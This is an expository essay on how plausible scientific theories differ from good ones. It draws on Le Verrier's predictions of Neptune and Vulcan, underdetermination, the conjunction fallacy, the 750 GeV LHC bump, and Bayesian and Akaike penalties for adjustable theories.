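# Producing good scientific theories compared with generating plausible ones

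## What is the difference between a plausible theory and a good one?

A scientific theory explains a set of facts by describing what produces them. Several incompatible theories can usually explain the same facts, and at most one of them is right, so scientists and philosophers have long looked for ways to tell a theory that merely could be right from one that people can rely on. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier (1811–1877) produced a famous example of each. Twice he found a planet straying from its calculated path and concluded that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers found the first of these unseen planets, Neptune, in 1846, less than a degree from where he had predicted, but the second, Vulcan, does not exist.

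### Two unseen planets

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that earlier observers had recorded it as a star, as far back as 1690. Nobody could compute an orbit that fitted both the old positions and the new ones. Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows his work through the records of the French Academy of Sciences. He first recalculated how Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus, which shrank the discrepancy but left it far larger than the errors of observation. He then considered other possible causes: a thin substance in space that slowed the planet, a large moon, a comet, or a law of gravity that broke down at great distances from the Sun. He dismissed the first three and kept the fourth as a last resort, which left an undiscovered planet beyond Uranus as the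 remaining explanation.

Inferring an unseen planet from its effect on another planet's orbit is hard, and Le Verrier's first set of equations had thirteen unknowns. He cut them to nine by making some guesses, as the science writer Thomas Levenson explains in *What Ever Happened to Planet Vulcan* (2016). He assumed the new planet moved in roughly the same plane as the others. He based his starting estimate of its distance on Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, which put it about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. On 31 August 1846 he gave the Academy an orbit, a mass and a current position for the planet. He added that a good telescope would show it as a small disc 3.3 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while a star would appear as a point.

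His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle called out the stars he saw while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a detailed new chart. In less than an hour they reached one that was not on the chart (Kent, 2011, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*). It had a disc 3.2 arcseconds wide.

Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. Its perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that this pull should move the perihelion by 526.7 arcseconds a century. He then checked his theory against 21 timings of Mercury's transits across the face of the Sun, made between 1697 and 1848. The perihelion was moving about 38 arcseconds a century faster than he had calculated (the modern figure is 43), and once he added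 that amount, his theory matched every transit to within a second. Again he looked for a known cause. Laskar reports that a Venus one-tenth heavier would explain the extra motion, but the theory would then no longer match the observed slow change in the tilt of the Earth's axis. So Le Verrier proposed that there was unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, either a planet or, since nobody had noticed one crossing the Sun, a swarm of smaller bodies.

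Before anyone had searched for either planet, an astronomer would have had trouble ranking the two proposals. Both anomalies were real, Le Verrier had accounted for the known planets with great care, and each time he proposed a familiar kind of cause, acting by a law that had worked for a century and a half. Vulcan even had an advantage, because astronomers had already found one planet by the same reasoning. The idea doesn't look absurd in hindsight, either. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) calculates that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun every three days or so, would produce Mercury's extra motion, and astronomers now know that such planets are very common around Sun-like stars.

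The two theories differed more in what astronomers could check than in how believable they were. Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably for only about thirty years, as the two planets passed each other, and the timing of that disturbance helped show where Neptune was. The excess in Mercury's precession was a single steady rate, which could be explained by a heavy body close to the Sun or a lighter one further out. Astronomers therefore couldn't use the 1859 proposal to work out where to point a telescope.

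People reported seeing Vulcan anyway. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a body cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him about his instruments, and left convinced. More reports followed from Istanbul, Iowa and elsewhere. In 1876 a trained astronomer, Heinrich Weber, reported a sighting from China, and *The New York Times* declared that "Vulcan exists". Photographs from Greenwich showed that Weber had seen a sunspot. Le Verrier had meanwhile chosen five older sightings that might belong to one planet, computed an orbit from them, and announced a possible transit for 2 or 3 October. When nothing crossed the Sun, he replied, as Levenson recounts, that the orbit might be more steeply tilted than he had assumed, so the next transit might come in the spring or not for five years or more. Nothing crossed in the spring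 either, and he died that September. Mercury's extra motion was real, but explaining it took a different law of gravity, a possibility Le Verrier had set aside in 1846 as a last resort. Albert Einstein supplied that law in 1915.

### Known facts and new ones

Neptune and Vulcan both began as plausible theories. A plausible theory fits the known facts and offers a believable mechanism, whether or not it is right. The mechanism is what would cause those facts, in this case an extra mass pulling on a planet. Without a mechanism, a theory is only a description. For example, adding 38 arcseconds a century to the tables for Mercury described the planet's motion almost perfectly but did not explain it.

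A good theory also explains facts that played no part in building it, and does so better than its rivals. Le Verrier built his theory of Neptune from the positions of Uranus. The theory also accounted for the uncharted star that astronomers found from Berlin and for the star's disc, neither of which he had used to build it. Rival explanations, such as drag from thin matter in space or a moon of Uranus, gave no reason to expect either. The theory of Vulcan never had a success of this kind. *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (2016), an essay by Levenson in the magazine Nautilus, calls the reasoning behind Vulcan impeccable but includes it among "the uncounted plausible ideas that didn't work".

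Philosophers distinguish accommodation, which is fitting a theory to results its author already knew, from advance prediction, which is deriving a result from the theory before anyone has observed it. The distinction grew out of an eighteenth- and nineteenth-century dispute over theories about unobservable things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) summarises. Critics complained that an author could always adjust such a theory to fit any amount of data. The new tilt given to Vulcan's orbit in 1876 is a fair example of such an adjustment. But accommodation isn't wrong in itself. Le Verrier adjusted Neptune's orbit just as freely to fit Uranus, and otherwise he would have had no predicted position to send to Berlin.

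A good theory explains facts that its author didn't use to build it, even if those facts were already known. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for half a century when Einstein explained it, but he had not built his theory to fit it.

A good theory also doesn't have to be right in every detail. Le Verrier put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's and said it could not be less than 35, but it is about 30. His estimate of the planet's mass was roughly double the true value. In 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce concluded that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had predicted, and that Galle's discovery was "a happy accident". Kent describes the uproar over this claim, which Harvard's president, Edward Everett, asked Peirce to suppress. Peirce was right, though, that Neptune's orbit differed from the predicted one.

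In 1848 Le Verrier answered critics who called his prediction lucky. He pointed out that a calculation can place a planet too far away, as his had, if it also makes the planet heavier to offset the weaker pull. Nothing similar could have offset an error in direction. That seems a sufficient reply, but it also limits what Galle's observation in Berlin confirmed. The observation supported the claim that a planet was pulling on Uranus from a certain direction, but not Le Verrier's figure for its distance, which relied on Bode's law and which better observations soon showed to be wrong.

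### Discovery and justification

Le Verrier arrived at both planets by the same method, so the method cannot explain the difference between them. Philosophers have long distinguished how a person comes to have an idea from what justifies accepting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* sets out an influential account of discovery that the English scholar William Whewell gave in 1840. For Whewell, a discovery starts with a "happy thought", for which no recipe exists. The thought depends less on luck than its name suggests. Whewell compared the fact that triggers it to a spark that fires a gun "already loaded and pointed". The discoverer then uses the thought to bind scattered facts together, sharpening both the idea and the facts. The last step is verification, in which the idea has to account for what people already know, predict things nobody has observed,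 and explain kinds of fact other than the one that prompted it. In these terms, the Vulcan hypothesis began with a happy thought and bound the facts together skilfully, but it was never verified.

Twentieth-century philosophers drew a sharper line between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", terms now associated with Hans Reichenbach. Many of them left the study of discovery to psychology. They argued that no rule could govern how people come up with ideas, but that there were standards for testing an idea, and that its origin had no bearing on its merit. *On Reichenbach's Distinction between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* treats this distinction as a modern form of the older contrast between genesis and validity. It also reports critics' main complaint, that Reichenbach's account was one-sided and underrated what discovery and justification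 have in common.

The critics are right that the origin of an idea can be some evidence for it. An astronomer in 1859 had better reason to take an unseen planet seriously if Le Verrier proposed it than if a stranger did. But Le Verrier had correctly predicted only one planet before, and that success was weak evidence for Vulcan compared with the evidence against it from repeated failed searches.

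### Considering, pursuing and believing

The split between discovery and justification also leaves out the great deal of work between having an idea and accepting it, and the decision about whether the idea deserves that work. The philosopher Larry Laudan therefore distinguished several attitudes that a scientist can take to a theory, including entertaining it, pursuing it and accepting it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) build on that list in *Rationally warranted promise*. Entertaining a theory means treating it as worth considering. Accepting it means holding that the evidence shows it to be true, or at least allows scientists to treat it as true. They borrow Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit as stating the idea precisely, relating it to other ideas, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences and testing them. A scientist can do all of this without believing the idea or even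 thinking it probable.

The history of Neptune shows that judging a theory plausible is different from judging it worth pursuing. By the early 1830s several astronomers were considering a planet beyond Uranus. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, granted that the idea was plausible but advised against working on it, because he thought the answer would have to wait until Uranus had gone round the Sun several times, and each orbit takes 84 years. In Berlin, the director of the observatory let Galle look for the planet, though he apparently thought the search was futile. He was still right to allow it, because the search would take only a night at the telescope and finding a planet would be worth much more than that.

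This way of thinking about pursuit goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He observed that hypotheses come in great numbers, while checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Duerr and Fischer therefore treat the choice as an investment under uncertainty, weighing how much a project could teach and how likely it is to succeed against the resources it needs. An improbable idea that is easy to test can be a better choice than a probable one that is hard to test. Some projects are worth pursuing because either result would be informative. From the 1980s, physicists expected collisions at the Large Hadron Collider to teach them a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, extends this standard to how hypotheses are generated, arguing that a method of generating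 them is good if it yields ones worth pursuing.

Accepting a theory takes stronger evidence than pursuing it. Analogy and rules of thumb are good grounds for starting work on an idea but poor grounds for believing it, and a field can sensibly pursue two rival theories at once even though they cannot both be true. Lichtenstein (2021) notes in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* that some philosophers dispute whether accepting a theory means believing it to be even approximately true. That dispute matters less here than the difference between pursuing a theory and accepting it. The analogy with Neptune was an excellent reason to search for Vulcan near the Sun, and a thorough search would have been worthwhile even if it found nothing, because astronomers would then have looked for another cause. But Vulcan's supporters, including Le Verrier and the newspapers, mistook the analogy for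 a reason to believe that the planet was there.

That mistake does more damage the longer a theory goes untested. Galle looked for Neptune 23 days after Le Verrier presented the final calculation, so hardly anyone had time to put too much trust in the prediction. Mercury's extra motion went unexplained for 56 years. For much of that time, astronomers had only brief, rare chances to look for a small body near the Sun, and after each failure they could propose another orbit. When tests are slow or rare, a plausible theory can gain supporters and refinements for decades, or indefinitely if no test is possible, without anyone learning whether it is good. Technology forecasts can also be slow to test. A forecaster can make a forecast plausible by fitting the record of past progress and describing a believable mechanism for what comes next, but the events that would settle the matter may be decades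 away, and governments and companies often have to act before then. In the meantime, anyone who wants to test the forecast has to look for consequences that can be checked sooner and that the forecaster did not already know.

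## Why are plausible theories so easy to generate?

A plausible theory has to fit the known facts, and for almost any set of facts, a great many theories do. In a small enough example, we can count them.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a forager describes mushrooms by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red and whether the stem has a ring. Five features give 2⁵ = 32 kinds of mushroom. A complete rule about which kinds are safe to eat marks each of the 32 as safe or poisonous, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

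The forager then learns whether 20 of the kinds are safe or poisonous. Only about one rule in a million agrees with all 20 results, but that still leaves 2¹² = 4,096 rules. For each of the 12 remaining kinds, half of these rules classify it as safe and half as poisonous, so the 20 results alone provide no evidence about any of them. Learning about a 21st kind would halve the number of rules, but the remaining rules would still split evenly on each of the other 11 kinds.

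More features make this much worse. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calculates that with forty yes-or-no features, a learner who took every possible rule seriously would need to see over a trillion examples to identify the right one. It would never generalise and would only end up with a list of everything it had seen.

A plausible theory also needs a believable mechanism, and most of the forager's 4,096 rules would lack one because they are arbitrary lists of exceptions. But even if someone could think of a believable mechanism for only one rule in a hundred, about forty would remain. Scientific theories usually involve measured quantities, which allow even more candidates. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a very flexible curve will also fit the random errors in the measurements, which statisticians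 call overfitting.

### Duhem, Quine and Goodman

Philosophers call it underdetermination when several incompatible theories fit the same evidence. The French physicist Pierre Duhem reached the problem by thinking about failed predictions in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Every prediction depends on the hypothesis being tested and on assumptions about the instruments, other laws and what else is present. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

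Duhem's best-known example concerns light. Isaac Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles. Duhem replied that the experiment counted against the particle theory's assumptions taken together, so someone could perhaps keep the particles and change another assumption. His point was reasonable, since Albert Einstein had proposed a quite different particle theory of light the year before Duhem's book came out.

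Le Verrier twice had to choose between changing the law of gravity and changing the list of planets, because his calculations relied on both. Each time he changed the list, which was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury. Duhem thought physicists settle such questions by "good sense", which he distinguished from logic.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere. They could dismiss an observation as a hallucination, or even revise the laws of logic. He later suggested that two incompatible theories might agree about every possible observation, so no evidence could decide between them. Duhem had claimed much less. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that nobody had shown a suitable adjustment always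 exists, unless trivial ones count, such as changing the meanings of words. Foucault's result defeated the particle theory that Newton's followers held, even if it did not defeat every theory involving particles.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) moved the problem from failed predictions to successful ones. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and found to be green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue.

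Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial for mentioning a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need to mention a date to define "green". He instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in none. This describes what people do accurately enough, but it doesn't explain why the habit should lead them to the truth.

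### Which rivals deserve attention?

Working scientists seldom worry about grue, and with good reason, since most logically possible rivals to a theory are not serious ones. Larry Laudan argued in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that evidence can be logically compatible with two theories and still support one much better than the other. Scientists therefore don't have to take a theory seriously just because no observation strictly contradicts it.

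The reply seems right, but it needs a way to rank theories other than by fit, because all the surviving theories fit. In machine learning, such a ranking is called an inductive bias. A textbook example that Yudkowsky uses shows its benefit and its possible drawback. A learner wants to know which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and temperature, humidity and wind have two values each, which makes 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible rules. A learner who allows all these rules has to see all 24 kinds of day to find the right one. Suppose instead that, for each feature, a rule can only require a particular value or ignore the feature, as in "play when it is warm and humid". That leaves 109 rules, counting "never play". If each new day eliminates about half of the remaining rules, seven days are enough to find the right one.

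The drawback is that the 109 rules do not include "play when it is sunny or warm". Suppose that is the true rule, and the learner sees two good days, one sunny, cold, dry and calm and the other sunny, warm, humid and windy, and then a bad day that is rainy, cold, humid and calm. The only one of the 109 rules that fits all three days is "play when it is sunny", which is wrong about every warm day without sun.

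So the reply to Goodman and Quine works only if the ranking favours theories that are more likely to be true and the right theory is among those being considered, which it may not be if nobody has thought of it yet. Long experience with emeralds and other minerals lets us meet both conditions well enough to dismiss grue. In a new field, scientists have much less experience to draw on, and the rival theories they face, like the competing explanations of Mercury's motion, are rarely as implausible as grue.

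### Detail and the feeling of understanding

People often rank theories by how believable they sound, and a more detailed story can sound more believable even though it is less probable. A and B can both be true only if A is true, so the probability of both can never exceed the probability of A alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people follow this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman named Linda, aged 31, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

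Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share who made the error fell to 57%. In another problem, the error rate fell sharply when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description instead of asking for a percentage. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

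In another experiment, at a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the whole story seem over three times as likely, although it required more to happen. Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 33% chance.

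Detail is useful in a theory when somebody can check it. Le Verrier's prediction about Neptune's disc made his theory less probable before the search, but much better supported afterward. Adding a cause that nobody can check also makes a theory less probable, with no chance of gaining support from a test.

A believable mechanism can also make people think they understand more than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked Yale students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. The students then wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and for some devices fell further after a question that required knowing the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.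 It was much weaker for facts, and they found little or none for procedures, such as baking biscuits, or for the plots of films. People seem to mistake recognising a device's parts for knowing how the parts produce the result. Somebody who hears that an unseen planet pulls on Mercury may feel that this explains Mercury's orbit without being able to say how heavy the planet is or where it must be.

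Writing out the full mechanism is a good remedy for this illusion. Physicists routinely do this by stating their mechanisms as equations and calculating the consequences. But people can still propose a complete mechanism for an effect that doesn't exist.

### An excess at 750 GeV

On 15 December 2015, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, presented results from two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS. Both had recorded slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of around 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles, predicts no particle with that mass. An unknown particle that decayed into two photons would have produced this kind of excess.

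Physicists measure how surprising an excess is in standard deviations, or sigma, and by convention claim a discovery at 5 sigma. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reported an excess with a local significance of 3.9 sigma, which describes how unlikely so large a bump would be at that particular mass if there were no new particle. But ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses, and a bump at any of them would have attracted attention. Correcting for this reduced the significance to 2.1 sigma. *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) reported 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 after a similar correction. According to *Theorizing about the LHC's 750 GeV bump* (Physics World, 2016), the corrected figures correspond to chances of about 1 in 20 for ATLAS and 1 in 10 for CMS.

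Theorists began publishing at once. The blog post *A Bump at the Large Hadron Collider* (2015) noted ten papers on the day after the announcement, none of which explained the bump as noise. Its author offered to bet £1 against £6,000 that later measurements would not confirm the signal. In *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV* (2016), the theorist Alessandro Strumia counted 101 papers by Christmas Day and 263 by 1 March. By the end of July there were about 500.

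The mechanisms in these papers differed greatly. In April, *Physical Review Letters* published four of them together. One proposed a relative of the Higgs boson, and another a composite particle held together by a new strong force. The third proposed a "sgoldstino" from a less common version of supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner. In the fourth, much heavier particles decayed into the two photons plus something else, so there need not be a particle at 750 GeV. In *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess*, Strumia (2016) concluded that the bump "could be everything, including nothing" after reviewing several hundred papers, including ones that tied it to extra dimensions, string theory, dark matter, neutrino masses and the rapid expansion of the early universe.

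Explaining the bump took little effort because the data demanded so little. In what Strumia calls "the everybody's model", a theorist adds one neutral particle of mass M to the Standard Model, along with some charged particles through which it decays into photons. The rate Γ of that decay is then roughly

Γ/M ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ X², with X ≈ N q² y M/m

Here N is the number of charged particles, q their electric charge, y the strength of their link to the new particle, and m their mass. If the bump was narrow, matching the data required Γ/M to be around one in a million, so X had to be about 4. Four particles of charge 1 would work, as would one particle of charge 2. Theorists could adjust four quantities to match what was in effect one number, so they could hardly fail. Kai Schmidt-Hoberg (2016), in *Particle physics going 'gaga'*, remarked that a working model was "almost too simple to write down".

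Theorists did meet some limits. The simplest version of supersymmetry could not produce the bump, and a broad bump, which the ATLAS data slightly favoured, was much harder to explain than a narrow one. Most of the models also implied other effects that physicists could look for, such as decays into other pairs of particles, but those searches became unnecessary when both experiments announced in August 2016 that the excess had disappeared. CMS collected about four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015. In *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) found nothing unusual near 750 GeV in the new data. Adding those data to the 2015 results at the same collision energy cut the local significance from 2.9 sigma to 0.8. Strumia added a note to his review calling the excess "a disproportionate amplification of a quantum fluctuation".

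A particle theorist who blogs as Jester defended the response in *After the hangover* (2016). The pooled data from both detectors had given a local significance of 4.4 sigma, the measurement was simple, and theorists had waited thirty years for a clue to physics beyond the Standard Model. These were reasonable grounds for pursuing the idea, since papers take little effort to write and more data were only months away. Jester also counts the ease of writing a model as a reason for excitement, which is harder to accept. That ease did show that a new particle would not conflict with much else that physicists knew, unlike some other anomalies. But it did not help physicists choose among hundreds of models, and writing more papers did not make the particle more likely to exist.

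Physicists call such a rush of papers "ambulance chasing". During this rush, Mihailo Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modelled mathematically how they grow. He treated the number of new papers each day as random, with an average that falls as interest fades and authors use up the available ideas. If the average falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement, the total keeps growing but ever more slowly, like a logarithm. If it falls exponentially, the total levels off. Each version has two adjustable numbers, and each could fit nine episodes dating back to 2007, including the 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, which turned out to be an experimental error. Neither version depends on whether the effect is real. Backović thought most authors had scientific motives, but that ambition also played a part, since careers in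 the field depend heavily on citations.

Backović then tested his own theory on new data. The exponential version fit the full record of past episodes better overall, but it was worse at forecasting the rest of an episode from its early days. He therefore fitted the 1/t version to the first 50 days of the 750 GeV papers and forecast 271 papers by 1 June, give or take 33. According to CP3's *Chasing the 750 di-gamma excess* (2016), a page that Backović kept at his research centre, the count stayed close to the curve for about 130 days. By 10 May the forecast was failing. Backović blamed new results that the experiments had presented in March, because he had assumed there would be no major announcement before the summer. He may well be right, but as Duhem would have pointed out, no one could tell from the failed forecast whether that assumption or the curve was wrong.

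## How does evidence favour a precise theory over a flexible one?

The models of the 750 GeV bump fitted the data easily because they were so adjustable. Such a fit should count for less than a fit by a theory with nothing to adjust, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much less. A flexible theory can match the data slightly better than a precise one and still be far less probable.

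### Bayes' theorem

Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman and amateur mathematician, proved a theorem about how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It appeared in 1763, two years after his death. For two competing theories A and B, it says:

posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The prior odds compare the theories' probabilities before the data, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood of A, written P(data | A), is the probability of getting these data if A is true. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two theories' likelihoods, which measures how far the data shift the odds.

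*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) gives the example of a known prankster who offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore. Suppose his friend thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so one head makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin. After five heads in a row the odds are 32 to 1. Both theories are still consistent with the results, but a single tail would have ruled out the two-headed coin, while a fair coin could have produced any sequence.

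Now add a theory with an adjustable parameter. The coin is bent, and its chance p of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Anyone who sets p to 1 after seeing the tosses can explain five heads perfectly. But nobody knew p beforehand, so the theory's likelihood has to be an average over all the values p could have taken. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood:

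P(five heads | bent coin) = ∫₀¹ p⁵ dp = 1/6

The number of heads in five tosses can be anything from 0 to 5, and the bent-coin theory gives each of these six results a probability of 1/6. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a theory that allows every result can give only a little to each. The two-headed theory gives all its probability to five heads. Five heads therefore favour it over the bent-coin theory by 6 to 1, even though a coin bent so that it always lands heads would fit the result just as well.

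Publishers of mathematical tables once used random rounding to catch copyists. According to Jefferys and Berger, a compiler would work out each value to one extra digit and, where that digit was a 5, round up or down at random. A table of 1,000 sines has about 100 such entries, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, possible patterns of rounding. A copied table is certain to repeat the original pattern, whereas an independently calculated one could have any of them, so a match favours copying by a Bayes factor of about 10³⁰. Even a judge who strongly trusted the second publisher would find it hard to keep believing that the table was independent.

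### Mercury's orbit

By the 1920s few astronomers believed in Vulcan, but some still hoped to explain Mercury's extra motion without giving up Newton's theory. Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity, argued in 1921 for rings of matter around the Sun. Others had suggested that the Sun was slightly flattened, or that gravity weakened with distance a little differently than Newton had said. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could adjust until the result matched Mercury's motion. Einstein's general theory of relativity had no such quantity. Once physicists knew the speed of light and the strength of gravity, the theory allowed only one value for the extra motion, 42.9 arcseconds a century.

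Poor put the observed excess at 41.6 arcseconds, and Jefferys and Berger convert his margin of error into a standard deviation of 2.0. They assume that errors of measurement follow the familiar bell-shaped normal curve. The likelihood of Einstein's theory is then the height, at 41.6, of a curve centred on 42.9:

P(41.6 | Einstein) = 1/(2.0 × √(2π)) × exp[−(41.6 − 42.9)² / (2 × 2.0²)] ≈ 0.16

For the adjustable Newtonian theory, they have to decide what an astronomer should have expected before seeing the measurement. Newton's theory had worked so well that small departures from it were more believable than large ones, so they centre the curve on zero. An effect as large as 100 arcseconds would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice, so they take a standard deviation of 50. Allowing for the error of measurement as well raises this to √(50² + 2.0²) =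 50.04, which gives:

P(41.6 | adjustable Newton) = 1/(50.04 × √(2π)) × exp[−41.6² / (2 × 50.04²)] ≈ 0.0056

The ratio is 28.6, so Poor's own figures favour Einstein's theory, which he was attacking, by about 29 to 1. If the adjustable theory could be set to exactly 41.6 after the fact, its likelihood would be 0.20, higher than that of Einstein's theory. Its actual likelihood is lower because most of its other settings imply values far from 41.6.

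The standard deviation of 50 looks like the weak point of this calculation, since somebody had to choose it. Repeating the calculation with other values gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the adjustable theory (arcseconds a century) | Bayes factor in favour of Einstein |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 42 | 28 |
| 50 | 29 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 200 | 83 |

With a narrow curve, 41.6 is too far from zero to be likely. With a wide one, the theory spreads so much probability over other values that little remains for 41.6. The factor in Einstein's favour is therefore at least 27.76, whatever the width. Jefferys and Berger also show that, without assuming a normal curve, the evidence still favours Einstein's theory by at least 15 to 1 for any curve that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides. The adjustable theory does best when every value between about −46 and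 +46 is equally likely. The measurement then narrows this 92-arcsecond range to a band about 5 arcseconds wide, and the theory's likelihood shrinks in roughly that proportion. Statisticians call this fraction the Occam factor, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher known for advising people to prefer simpler explanations.

The symmetry is questionable, though, because a planet inside Mercury's orbit could only have moved the perihelion forwards. Its supporters could fairly have ignored the negative half of the range, which would have cut the lower bound to about 7.5 to 1. That is still evidence for Einstein, but much weaker.

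The Bayes factor must also be multiplied by the prior odds. An astronomer who in 1921 gave relativity one chance in a hundred against the adjustable theory would have reached odds of about 29 to 99, or a probability of 22%, and could reasonably have waited for more evidence.

### Overfitting and Akaike's criterion

Statisticians who prefer not to assign prior probabilities to theories can instead estimate how well a theory will predict future measurements, which penalises flexibility for a different reason.

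Suppose somebody drops a weight and measures its position s at seven equally spaced times. Galileo's law of falling bodies is a quadratic, s = a + ut + ½gt², with three adjustable numbers. A polynomial with terms up to t⁶ has seven, enough to pass exactly through all seven points, so it fits the existing measurements better. But if Galileo's law is right and the measurements have random errors of about 1 mm, the quadratic's prediction of the weight's true position at the eighth time will typically be off by about 1.6 mm, and the sixth-degree curve's by about 59 mm. The sixth-degree curve's four extra terms have fitted only the errors in the first seven measurements, and the curve swings away from the true path after the last of them. Jefferys and Berger fit both curves to seven distances that Galileo recorded in 1608, when he rolled a ball down a ramp and off the edge of a table. The sixth-degree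 curve matches all seven but gives implausible distances for higher starting points.

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate accuracy on new data using only the old data. His criterion gives each model a score:

score = ln(likelihood at the best-fitting settings) − number of adjustable parameters

An adjustable parameter that corresponds to nothing real raises the log-likelihood of the data it is fitted to by half a unit on average, because it fits some of their errors. It lowers the log-likelihood of new data by half a unit on average, because those errors will not recur. Subtracting one unit from the fitted log-likelihood for each parameter corrects for both effects. In the example of the falling weight, the four extra terms would raise the log-likelihood by about 2 units on average, but the correction would subtract 4.

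Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, used this result to argue that data can help scientists choose the form of a curve, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each kind of curve will predict. On the traditional view, data cannot indicate the form, so scientists have to rely on simplicity, background theory or prior belief. Forster and Sober's argument justifies simplicity by its effect on predictive accuracy, without assuming that nature is simple. Simplicity helps most when data are scarce, because the penalty for an extra parameter stays the same as data accumulate, while the benefit of a parameter that describes something real keeps growing. With seven measurements of a falling weight, a term for air resistance may not be worth including, but with thousands it probably will be.

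Akaike's penalty is often much milder than the Bayesian one. For Mercury, Einstein's theory scores −1.8 and the adjustable Newtonian theory −2.6. That difference is equivalent to a factor of only 2.2, compared with 29 under the Bayesian method. The two methods measure different things. Once the adjustable theory is set to 41.6, it will predict the next measurement of Mercury's orbit almost as well as Einstein's theory does. This makes it useful for producing tables of Mercury's position, but it is a poor reason to believe the theory.

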